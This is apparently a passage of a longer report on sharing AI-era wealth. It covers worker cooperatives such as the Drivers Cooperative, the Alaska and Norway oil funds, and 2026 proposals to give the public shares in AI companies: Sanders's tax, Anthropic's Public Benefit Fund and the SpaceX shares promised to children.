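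Giving each member one vote did not settle the dispute. Drivers elected a Driver Board, but its advice didn't bind the directors. In May 2023, 16 Driver Board members demanded that Forman resign, alleging that the cooperative was losing $50,000 a month, which the directors denied. One driver told Khafagy that "it was like the drivers were powerless." Forman stepped down that October. In December, two directors declared a state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years, although the bylaws had no rule allowing this.

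By the summer of 2024, the cooperative's revenue was down about 60 percent from 2022. It had recruited 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 were working full time. It had stopped paying for the mapping service its app relied on. Forman and the engineers continued to develop the app at a new company and offered it to cooperatives elsewhere. Bittensor's stakers had a similar experience when Covenant left, but the drivers, unlike the stakers, had been members of the organization that paid for the software.

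Members elected a new board in September 2024, and a year later the cooperative was using the app again. In 2026 it was still operating at what Forman calls "narrow profitability", mainly carrying patients and people with disabilities. Forman puts its total revenue so far at over $12 million, of which about 85 percent went to drivers. The cooperative earned more than half of that revenue in 2021 and 2022.

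A sister cooperative in Colorado launched in September 2024, with drivers keeping 80 percent of the fare, according to CBS News' *New Colorado rideshare app eliminates unfair fares for drivers, riders*. It suspended service the following April because of faults in the app and later relaunched with a new one, Denver7 reports. By 2026 it had about 1,200 drivers and 2,000 rides a month, according to Denverite. That is fewer than two rides a month per driver.

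These cooperatives have influenced the law, however. Tortorici reports that the Colorado cooperative helped cut the state's registration fee for ride-hailing companies from $115,000 to $16,000, which makes it easier for small competitors to start.

### What researchers have found

Worker cooperatives in general last at least as long as other firms, so the Drivers Cooperative is a poor guide to them. In France, about 11 percent of both cooperatives and other firms closed each year from 1979 to 1998, according to Pérotin. The most careful study, Burdín's *Does workers' control affect firm survival?*, used social security records to compare every worker-managed firm in Uruguay with conventional firms from January 1997 to July 2009. A later version, *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (2013), leaves out very small firms, adjusts for differences in taxes, and finds that worker-managed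 firms had a 29 percent lower risk of closure.

Burdín (2014), in *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?*, found that worker-managed firms were less likely to close, and links the difference to steadier employment. If 10 percent of conventional firms closed each year, 7.1 percent of worker-managed firms would. After ten years, 35 percent of the conventional firms and 48 percent of the worker-managed ones would still be open. The result holds in statistical models that allow for unmeasured differences between firms. But workers choose which firms to take over or start, so some of the gap may come from that choice rather than from worker control. The advantage also comes from services. Pérotin reports that Burdín found no difference in manufacturing or in transport, the Drivers Cooperative's own industry.

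The largest study that Pérotin reviews estimates that conventional firms in several industries would produce more if they kept the same workers and equipment but organized them as employee-owned firms do. This is narrower than the claim in Pérotin's summary that worker cooperatives "are more productive than conventional businesses". A state study, the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (2025), calls the evidence that worker ownership improves jobs strong, but the evidence on firm performance only fairly strong.

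Pérotin also finds that worker cooperatives have much narrower gaps between executives' pay and everyone else's, and more stable employment. When business is bad, cooperatives tend to cut pay before they cut jobs. If a call center with 100 workers lost a fifth of its work to a chatbot, a conventional owner might dismiss 20 of them, while a cooperative might cut everyone's pay by 20 percent. The members would keep their jobs and shares, but their total income would fall by as much as if 20 had been dismissed, unless the chatbot also raised the cooperative's surplus.

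### Cooperatives and token networks compared

Members keep their stake because they can't sell it. Most recipients of Uniswap's airdrop sold, while a Mondragon member's capital normally stays in their account for a whole career. Fagor's case gives some support to Dixon's view that people don't own what they cannot sell, since its members could not take their savings out when they saw trouble coming. A cooperative could reduce the risk to members' savings by investing part of each account elsewhere, but it would then have less capital for its own business.

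Voting by member also protects small holders much better than voting by token. In the invented network from the introduction, two of the ten holders could outvote everyone else, but with one vote each, a majority would take six. Members can't gain votes by opening more accounts, because a cooperative can identify the people who work for it without scanning their irises. The events in New York show that equal votes are not enough if members elect a body with no power or if directors can postpone elections. Still, the drivers did eventually replace their board, while a small UNI holder has no realistic way to replace Uniswap's largest delegates.

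### Raising money for AI

The rules that protect members discourage investors. Someone who puts a million dollars into a cooperative gets no more votes than anyone else and no share that rises in value, so most outside money comes as loans or grants. By the end of 2022 the Drivers Cooperative owed $1.87 million, mostly to buyers of notes that pay a share of its revenue. A second crowdfunding campaign, which ended in April 2024, raised $52,172 of a possible $2.6 million, according to P2PMarketData's *The Drivers Cooperative on Wefunder 2023*. Forman had to personally guarantee a $400,000 credit line for payroll. The campaign page for Drivers Cooperative Colorado's *Drive Change* shows $6,547 raised toward a $30,000 goal.

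The problem extends beyond ride-hailing. Pérotin cites a study of British manufacturing in the early 1980s, which found that cooperatives made up a smaller share of new firms in industries that needed more capital and had riskier profits. AI development has both features to an extreme degree. Mondragon invested €406 million in 2025, and at that rate it would take about two centuries to invest the $86 billion that SpaceX raised when it listed.

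A cooperative could instead sell AI companies something its members already have, such as data. No cooperative seems to have published results from selling data or computing to AI companies. The closest example is Driver's Seat, a cooperative whose app records how long drivers work and how far they drive. According to DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*, it gives drivers the results and sells the data to local and state governments for planning. University of Colorado Boulder's *New study reveals conditions among Colorado rideshare drivers* (2022) combined Driver's Seat data with a survey and found that Denver drivers kept an average of $5.49 an hour after expenses. This finding can help drivers argue for higher wages, but it doesn't provide them with a dividend. Another cooperative, READ-COOP, owns Transkribus, an AI service that reads handwritten documents, but its members are mainly archives,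 libraries and universities.

### People without a job

Even a cooperative with plenty of capital would pay its surplus to the people who work there. One with 100 members and a surplus of €1 million, for example, could pay each member €10,000. Suppose it then buys AI systems that raise the surplus to €1.5 million and let 50 people do the work. If it dismisses nobody but doesn't replace members who retire, the remaining 50 will each get €30,000, while the young people who would have taken the other 50 jobs get nothing. Economic theory has long predicted that firms which maximize profit per member will stay small for this reason, at least in the short run. Pérotin's data are evidence against this, since existing cooperatives are larger on average than other firms, but those cooperatives still needed more workers in order to grow.

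Membership based on use would include people without jobs. A customer-owned AI service could refund its surplus in proportion to each customer's spending. But a company that spent $1 million would get 5,000 times as much as a laid-off worker who paid $200 for a year's subscription. The cooperative could instead share the surplus equally among members, but it would then need a way to stop people from joining only to collect it.

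## The Alaska and Norway funds: ownership through the state

A state can pay people who have no job and buy nothing, because they qualify as citizens or residents. Alaska has done so since 1982. Its Permanent Fund is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its people, and it funds an equal yearly payment to most residents. Norway's much larger fund helps finance the state budget instead of paying people directly.

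### From the oil field to the resident

Companies that pump oil on Alaska's state land pay the state a royalty, a share of what the oil is worth. In 1976 voters amended the constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into the Permanent Fund. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the amendment was meant to save for the future and to stop the state from wasting the oil money it expected.

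The fund has two parts. The principal holds the royalties, and legislators can't spend it without another constitutional amendment. The earnings reserve holds the investment earnings, which legislators can spend through the ordinary budget.

A state-owned company, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, invests both parts. About 35 percent is in listed shares, 20 percent in bonds and 16 percent in private equity, according to its *Committed to Alaskans* (2026). The rest is mostly in real estate, infrastructure and hedge-fund-like strategies. The private equity is worth nearly $20,000 per resident. Households in Chen's model can't buy shares in private firms, but through the fund even an Alaskan with no savings has an indirect stake in some.

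Each year the fund sends the state a fixed percentage of its value, called the draw. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) gives the rule:

draw = 5% × the fund's average value over five of the previous six fiscal years

The averaging protects the budget from market crashes. If the fund held steady for four years and then lost half its value in the fifth, the draw would fall by a tenth.

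Legislators then decide how much of the state's money to spend on dividends, and the Department of Revenue divides that sum equally among eligible residents, including children. To qualify, a person must generally have lived in Alaska for all of the previous year.

On June 30, 2026, the fund was worth $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is $124,000 for each of the 741,147 people who lived in Alaska in 2024. By the end of July, the fund's unaudited value had fallen to $87.9 billion, a drop about the size of the new fiscal year's draw.

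Alaska has put aside slightly more than $120,000 per resident, the amount the household in the earlier examples needed. No token network has come near that. But Alaska's 2026 dividend was $1,200.

Most of the Alaska Permanent Fund's new money now comes from its investments rather than oil. In the year to June 2026, royalties added $535 million to the fund, while its investments earned $8.2 billion in realized income. Since 1977 the fund has earned $114.5 billion and paid out $51.4 billion of it for dividends and state services, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

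### Dividends since 1982

Alaska first planned to pay longer-term residents more. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* describes a 1980 law that gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. A resident since 1959 would have received $1,050 in the first year and a newcomer $50, so early arrivals would have received most of the money, much as Helium's first hosts did. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1982 because it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Alaska switched to equal payments, and the first was $1,000.

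For more than three decades after that, a formula set the amount:

dividend = 50% × 21% × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ number of recipients

Net income means dividends, interest, rent and profits from sales, but not gains on assets the fund still holds. If the fund earned $22.5 billion in net income over five years, the formula would set aside $2.36 billion for dividends, or about $3,500 each for 674,000 people.

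The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists every payment up to 2024. The smallest was $331 in 1984 and the largest $3,284 in 2022. A person who collected every dividend from 1982 through 2026 has received $55,031, an average of $1,223 a year. Families could count on a payment each October, but not on its size. The dividend more than doubled between 2013 and 2014, from $900 to $1,884, and fell by 60 percent between 2022 and 2023.

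### How Alaska's politicians cut the dividend

In May 2016 legislators approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Oil prices had collapsed and the state had a deficit of billions of dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that, and each Alaskan received $1,022. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority but didn't hold a vote.

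One sitting and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the formula to move the money automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017. The constitution forbids the state to reserve its revenue for a particular purpose, and the court found that the amendment exempts only money going into the fund, not the income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding" with other programs, according to the ruling, quoted in the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*.

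A few weeks later Alaskans received $1,100 each, when the formula would have given them more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The formula is still law, but it no longer determines the size of the dividend.

The table covers the years since the state began taking a fixed draw from the fund. The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025), and the last two shares are derived from the state's budget records.

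| Paid in | Dividend | Extra "energy relief" | Dividends as a share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,600 | | 38% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | | 37% |
| 2020 | $992 | | 22% |
| 2021 | $1,114 | | 24% |
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | 50% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | | 25% |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | 25% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | | 18% |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | 17% |

As the fund grew over these years, the draw rose from $2.7 billion to $4.0 billion, but the dividend shrank. If legislators had kept to the 2018 share, each recipient would have received about $2,230 in 2026. The Juneau Independent (2026) reports that the $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest dividend ever after inflation.

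The governor made the 2016 cut, but legislators made the latest one. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) shows that the governor asked for the full formula amount, $2.37 billion, for the 2026 dividend. The House voted for $992 million, enough for $1,500 each, and the final budget contained $674 million. KSTK (2026) reports that the extra $200 came from oil taxes and royalties, which rose because the war between the United States and Iran had pushed up the price of oil.

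A full dividend would have left the budget about $1.5 billion short, because the draw from the fund now supplies roughly two thirds of the money that Alaska's legislators can spend freely. The state has no personal income tax. Dividends compete with schools and roads for this money, and legislators have mostly favored schools and roads.

Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, calls the cut a tax. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, puts the formula dividend for 2026 at roughly $3,900 and the total withheld at $1.8 billion. He cites Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed." A cut takes the same number of dollars from everybody, so if each person loses $2,500, a family of three loses 15 percent of an income of $50,000 but 3 percent of an income of $250,000. Keithley (2026),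 in *Once you see the math on this, you can’t unsee it*, estimates that closing the deficit through dividend cuts takes 2.5 times as large a share of income from middle-income households as from the top fifth.

This is a good argument for taxing incomes rather than cutting the dividend. It is weaker if the alternative is closing schools, because poorer families also depend on public services and the withheld money stays in Alaska's budget. Small UNI holders get much less back from the tokens that go to Labs.

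Legislators also skipped the transfer they normally make from the fund's earnings reserve to its protected principal to keep the principal in step with inflation. For the year to June 2026 they moved nothing, although the estimated need was about $1.5 billion. The money stayed in the reserve, where a future legislature can spend it. The next year's budget includes the transfer again.

Even without such lapses, the draw may be too high. The corporation aims to earn 5 percent a year above inflation, which would cover the draw indefinitely. Over the five years to July 2026, it earned 6.27 percent a year before inflation. After a draw of 4 to 5 percent, that leaves 1 to 2 percent a year, less than prices rose in those years.

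### What the dividend does to work, poverty and crime

A common objection to paying everyone is that people will stop working. Alaska is the best place to test this because nearly everyone there has received the dividend for decades, but that also means there is no group of Alaskans without it to compare them with. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a combination of other states, a method called synthetic control.

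The method compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states that matched it before the dividend began. Suppose 64 percent of Alaskans had jobs then, compared with 60 percent of people in one state and 70 percent in another. An average that gives the first state 60 percent of the weight and the second 40 percent would also be 64 percent. If both Alaska and that average are at 66 percent in later years, the dividend has made no difference to employment. The actual study matched several characteristics at once, using the monthly survey behind the US unemployment figures.

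Jones and Marinescu found no effect of Alaska's dividend on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, an increase of 17 percent. They ran the same calculation for states that pay no dividend to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

They attribute this to two effects that canceled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, but people also spent the money locally, so shops and restaurants hired more staff. Consistent with this, employment did better in industries that sell to local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the country.

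The main weakness is that Jones and Marinescu had only a few years of data from before 1982, and Alaska was going through an oil boom that no mix of other states can match exactly. The dividend is also small, averaging about $100 a month. That is a tenth of the payment in the trial that Altman backed, which slightly reduced working hours. The Alaska result is therefore reassuring about payments of this size, but it provides little evidence about the effects of an income large enough to replace a wage.

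Matthew Berman and Random Reamey (2016), in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, estimated that the dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the federal poverty line each year, 2 to 3 percent of the population. Official figures miss part of this effect because census surveys ask only about the income of people aged 15 and over, which leaves out children's dividends. A family of four received $4,800 in 2026, equal to four fifths of the wages lost by the household in the earlier examples. Berman (2018) found that the dividend's effect on poverty among Indigenous families in rural Alaska was substantial but diminishing.

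The evidence on inequality is less clear. An equal payment should narrow the gap between incomes, since $1,200 adds 6 percent to an income of $20,000 and 0.6 percent to one of $200,000. But *Can an Oil-Rich Economy Reduce Its Income Inequality?* (Kozminski and Baek 2017) analyzed the state's history year by year and found that inequality rose with the dividend. With data from only one state, it is hard to separate the dividend's effect from the effects of oil prices and stock markets, which also change high incomes, so I trust the arithmetic more than this result.

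Paying once a year has side effects. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020), in *Universal Cash and Crime*, studied police reports in Anchorage around the payment dates. Substance-abuse incidents rose 14 percent the day after the payment and 10 percent over the next four weeks, while property crime fell 8 percent. The changes were small over a whole year.

### Norway's fund

Norway also turned oil into shares. The state takes most of the profit from its oil and gas fields through high taxes and direct ownership. It puts all of its net income from them into the fund, while Alaska's fund receives a quarter of the state's royalties. The central bank's investment arm then buys shares, bonds and some property, all outside Norway. Investing abroad keeps the oil money from pushing up Norwegian wages and prices, which would hurt the country's other exporters.

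It also means the fund doesn't depend on the Norwegian economy the way the savings of Fagor's members depended on their employer. If AI cut wages in Norway and raised the profits of American technology companies, the Norwegian state would lose some income tax but gain on its shares.

On September 30, 2026, Norway's fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026), or about $2.3 trillion (Jornal Económico, *Noruega*, 2026). That is about $410,000 for each of Norway's roughly 5.6 million people, more than three times as much per person as in Alaska.

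A rule from 2001 limits what the government may spend. Over time, it may take only the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government first put at 4 percent a year and lowered to 3 percent in 2017:

yearly spending ≤ 3% × value of the fund

At the fund's September value, the limit is about 660 billion kroner, or $69 billion. The rule allows more in a recession and less in a boom. The rule is a political agreement that parliament could change by an ordinary vote, but so far Norway has revised it only downward.

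The government needs that flexibility because the fund's value swings widely. It fell by 670 billion kroner between July and September 2026, slightly more than a year's spending under the rule. EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026) reports that a stronger krone, which makes foreign assets worth less in Norwegian money, reduced the fund's value by 472 billion. Investment losses reduced it by another 278 billion, and new money added 80 billion.

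The $69 billion goes into the state budget, where it pays for hospitals, schools and pensions or keeps taxes lower. Shared equally, it would be about $12,300 per person, twice what the household in the earlier examples lost. But no Norwegian receives a check or has a right to that share. How much a laid-off worker benefits depends on how much they use public services.

Alaska's check is more useful to somebody who has lost a wage, because it comes in cash and people don't have to be poor or unemployed to get it. It is also easier to cut, because it is one large line in the budget. Norway pays no dividend that could be cut, but a government could still spend the money on things that do little for Norwegians.

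### The five tests

Both funds earn money from thousands of companies and properties, so they will share in AI profits to the extent that those companies do. This income is real, unlike most of what Bittensor's stakers receive. But the gains from AI are diluted, since a fund with a tenth of its money in AI companies would grow by only 10 percent if those companies doubled in value.

The 2017 ruling showed that Alaskans have a weak legal claim to a payment. Ordinary shareholders can't force a company to pay a dividend either, but they can sell their shares. Alaskans have no way to sell their claims before a dividend cut makes them less valuable.

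That is also why there is hardly any problem of people selling their stakes. An Alaskan who was broke in 1990 couldn't sell the right to later dividends and still received $1,200 in 2026. Voters could sell that right collectively, though. Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, reports that Walker, running for governor again, proposed to end the dividend in return for a single payment of $10,000. That equals ten years of dividends at the 2026 rate, excluding the energy relief, or less than three years at the formula's rate.

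Ownership of Alaska's fund can't become concentrated. Every recipient gets an equal payment by design, so the Gini coefficient among them is 0. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 of its 741,147 residents, and counting the rest as receiving nothing raises the coefficient only to 0.16, compared with more than 0.99 among holders of UNI. No large holder can vote to take the money. Residents still can't fully protect the payout, because the governor, by veto, or a majority of the legislature can cut everyone's share at once, but residents elect both with one vote each.

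Both funds benefit only their own residents. The call center worker in Manila gets nothing from either, even if Norway owns shares in the company whose chatbot took over the job. World's grant is available across borders but is much smaller.

A new fund also needs money to start with. Alaska and Norway had a claim to the oil before any company pumped it. No state has a similar claim to the profits of AI companies, so it would have to tax them, buy their shares or persuade them to hand some over. Saving from taxes is slow. If a state puts aside D dollars per resident every year and reinvests a return of 5 percent after inflation, then after n years each resident's part is worth

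D × (1.05ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.05

Reaching $120,000 per person in 50 years, about the age of Alaska's fund, requires a D of $573 a year. Reaching it in 20 years requires $3,629, or about $1.2 trillion a year for a country of 340 million people. Nobody would receive a dividend in the meantime. A country that waited until wages had fallen would be too late to build a fund this way, which is one reason some 2026 plans would have the public take a large block of AI shares at the outset.

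## Plans of 2026 to give the public shares in AI companies

Building a public fund from taxes takes decades, but a government that takes shares in companies has a fund immediately. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several versions of this, from a tax that would take half of each large AI company to a gift of two shares per child. By late November, none of these plans had paid anyone.

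### Sanders's 50 percent tax

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would put a one-time 50 percent tax on companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, AI data centers and computing infrastructure, or advanced robotics, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The companies would pay in stock. A company with 100 million shares could pay by issuing another 100 million to a sovereign wealth fund, which would leave its existing shareholders with half of the business.

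Associated Press (2026) reports that companies that reach the $200 million threshold later would also owe the tax. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations, so that the tax applied only to those.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the writing, art, code and research of millions of people are a public resource, and that AI firms built their models on them without asking or paying those people. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth from AI, as Norwegians and Alaskans share in the wealth from oil.

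*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, promises a yearly dividend of 5 percent of the fund, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. With 340 million people,

payment per person = 5% × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million = $1,029

so the division is correct. A family of four would get about $4,100, roughly two thirds of what the household in the earlier examples lost and somewhat less than the same family received in Alaska in 2026.

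The source of the $350 billion a year is much less clear. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the fund could not sell its stock and that Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends. But a company pays the same dividend on every ordinary share, so a fund that owned half the shares would collect $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms currently make no profit. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value instead of 5, each person would get $206.

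Mollenkamp also writes that the bill would "authorize" the yearly spending. In the US budget, an authorization normally permits spending but does not provide the money, so Congress would probably have to vote on the payment every year, as Alaska's legislators do.

The $7 trillion figure is uncertain. A half stake in the taxed companies is worth that much only if the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the first half of 2026, and SpaceX was worth about $1.7 trillion in late November. Together they make up less than a fifth of that total. Much of the rest would presumably come from the AI arms of larger companies, which have no share price until those companies split them off.

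Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the stock, but the yearly payment would fall with share prices, leaving people who had come to depend on it with less. If AI companies lost half their value, even a full 5 percent payment would come to only $515 a person.

### Property, investment and votes

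David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). Any tax takes property, so the legal dispute would be about what kind of tax this is. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable here, but it doesn't require this for a tax on an activity. That is probably why the bill calls the tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". A court could still rule that a tax measured by a company's stock, and payable only in that stock, is a tax on property.

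The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the comparison with oil because Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources the state already owned, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders replies that human knowledge is a public resource too. But that knowledge didn't come only from Americans. A Filipino journalist whose articles were used to train a model has as good a claim as a journalist in Ohio, but would get nothing from the fund.

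The burden on shareholders, at least, would fall mostly on the wealthy. If ownership of AI companies resembles ownership of public stocks, the poorer half of households would give up 1 percent of the $7 trillion, or $70 billion in shares. Their equal claims on the fund would total about $3.5 trillion.

The tax could do more damage to investment in new companies. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail, and the tenth grows until the investor's stake is worth $15 million, for an overall profit of $5 million. If the tenth company then crosses the $200 million threshold, the tax cuts the stake to $7.5 million, and the investor has lost $2.5 million overall, with no refund for the nine failures. Supporters can correctly say that a one-time tax on OpenAI and Anthropic can't discourage investment that has already happened, but for startups the tax would be a permanent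 rule. Exempting startups would solve the problem, though established companies would then try to move their AI work into new ones.

Sanders also wants the public to have a say in what AI companies do. A seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares and could use them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. But owning half of the stock would give the fund half of the votes only if it got half of every class of share. SpaceX has 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten. If it paid the tax entirely in new Class A shares, the fund would own half of the company but have 18 percent of the votes.

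Critics think the commission would have too much power. Cato argues that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it profits from them. The American Action Forum, another think tank, adds that a single shareholder with the same goals at every AI company would tend to make rivals act alike. For this reason, American antitrust law bars anyone from serving as a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

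Norway avoids most of this conflict by buying only foreign shares, so it rarely regulates what it owns. An American fund for American AI companies can't do the same. It could give up its votes and keep the dividends, but Sanders considers the votes as important as the dividends because they would let the public stop developments that threaten jobs. How the commission voted would depend on who was president, although the list from Congress would limit the president's choice of members.

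The bill has little chance for now. It had no cosponsors the day after Sanders introduced it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), and BillTrack50 lists no action beyond its referral to a committee on June 18. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

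The public seems much keener than Congress. In a June survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly 70 percent of Americans supported making AI firms transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and 64 percent still did when the question named Sanders as a backer (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). The small drop suggests that the idea appeals to people who don't share Sanders's politics. But the same respondents gave other strict AI measures even more support, 81 and 89 percent, so the result may partly reflect general distrust of AI companies. Support might also fall if opponents campaigned on what the tax would do to voters' retirement savings.

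### OpenAI's proposal and the White House

In April, two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed its own "public wealth fund" in a policy plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including citizens with no investments. The Next Web describes the idea as voluntary. Sanders met with Altman, and people in the room told the Associated Press that the two remained far apart on how much the public should own.

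Altman had been more specific in 2021. In an essay titled *Moore's Law for Everything*, which Diamant summarizes, Altman proposed that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. All American adults would receive yearly payments in cash and company stock. If companies issued new shares for this, their original owners would be down to half after about 28 years:

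(1 ÷ 1.025)²⁸ = 0.50

Altman's earlier plan would eventually take as much stock as Sanders's would take at once. Investors would find it easier to accept, since a company that had just become large enough to pay would at first lose 2.5 percent of its stock instead of half. But people who received stock could sell it, as most recipients of Uniswap's airdrop did.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Amodei suggested that taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, and that accounts giving everyone some capital were another option. This is closer to Chen's remedy than to Dixon's.

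President Donald Trump promised in June that his administration would look into taking stakes in AI companies, according to Beecher Local. He had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but none existed as of June 2026. Cato estimates that his administration holds stakes or similar rights in 20 companies, including the chip maker Intel, though others dispute the estimate. Gioino notes that the administration has not passed any of that wealth on to the public.

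### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. At the $965 billion valuation, the shares would be worth about $48 billion, or $142 for each American. If the fund spent 5 percent of that each year, it could give every American $7 a year, or about 400,000 people $6,000 each. Workers who lost their jobs would therefore get far more help if the fund paid only them.

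Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says its proposed fund may make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It gives help for workers displaced by AI as an example of what the fund could support. But as of October 26, the company had not decided who would receive money or who would govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

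The fund's stake could grow beyond its initial 5 percent. For every 50 percent increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2 percent of the shares, but it could also decline to add anything. The fund's maximum stake depends on how Anthropic counts the increases. Suppose the company became worth ten times the baseline. If each step is half of the baseline, there would be 18 steps and the fund could reach 5 + 18 × 2 = 41 percent. If each step is 50 percent more than the last one, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15 percent. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to publish the thresholds in the coming months.

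The public would have no claim on the fund, which Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic set it up as a company rather than a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. A donor generally can't take back a gift to a charity, but a parent company can change what its subsidiary does unless it has bound itself not to. Anthropic's other stockholders lose little until the fund sells or gives away its shares. This may make it easier for them to approve the plan, but it could also make them reluctant to let money leave the fund.

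### Two SpaceX shares per child

The only plan that would make individuals shareholders is a gift to children. On October 19 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, promised every child in America one share of the company, and on November 25 he doubled the offer to two, one from SpaceX and one from himself. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, values the gift at $18.35 billion for the country's 72 million minors, or $255 per child.

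The shares are to go into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. A 2025 tax law created the accounts, and they opened in July 2026. The federal government puts $1,000 into the accounts of citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Other donors have added money, including $6.25 billion from the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who are giving $250 each to 25 million children.

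How many children will get SpaceX shares is still unclear. Lin (2026) writes in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that there were nearly 70 million accounts in October, and that the government had opened more than 60 million of them automatically. Parents have to verify their identity before they can manage one. SpaceX (2026) promises a share to every "currently active" account but hasn't explained whether that includes accounts parents have yet to claim. If it counted only accounts families opened themselves, fewer than 10 million children would qualify. The company also warns that the gift may need approval from the government and others.

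SpaceX said it would issue new shares for its half, so its existing shareholders would own about 0.5 percent less of the company. Musk owns roughly 45 percent and would bear almost half of this cost, plus the full cost of the half he is giving. SpaceX is due to transfer its shares in December, and Musk will give his in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer his stock.

Unlike the SpaceX tokens that Robinhood gave away, these are real shares with voting rights, but the votes will hardly matter. Even if 70 million children each received two shares, together they would have about 0.2 percent of the votes, while Musk controls about 82 percent.

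Families generally can't sell donated stock for five years, or until the account's childhood growth period ends at around age 18. If a family left a baby's shares alone and they grew 5 percent a year after inflation, $255 would become about $610 in 18 years. Musk also wrote that he would give another share to every child each year. At the same growth rate, a child who got a share worth $127 every year from birth would have about $3,600 at 18, or seven months of the missing pay in the earlier examples. That sum would earn $180 a year if it stayed invested. SpaceX might do much better than 5 percent, but its stock fell about 13 percent in the five weeks between Musk's two promises.

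Musk hasn't explained how the yearly gift would work, and a donor can stop giving at any time. Politics played some part in this plan. In June, Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026) reported that the administration had talked to the company about donating stock, and that a gift would help repair relations between Musk and Trump.

### Tax, corporate gift or individual account

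| | Sanders's fund | Anthropic's fund | SpaceX gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $7 trillion, $20,600 per American | $48 billion, $142 per American | $18 billion, $255 per child |
| Who decides who benefits | Congress | Anthropic | SpaceX and Musk, within the rules for the accounts |
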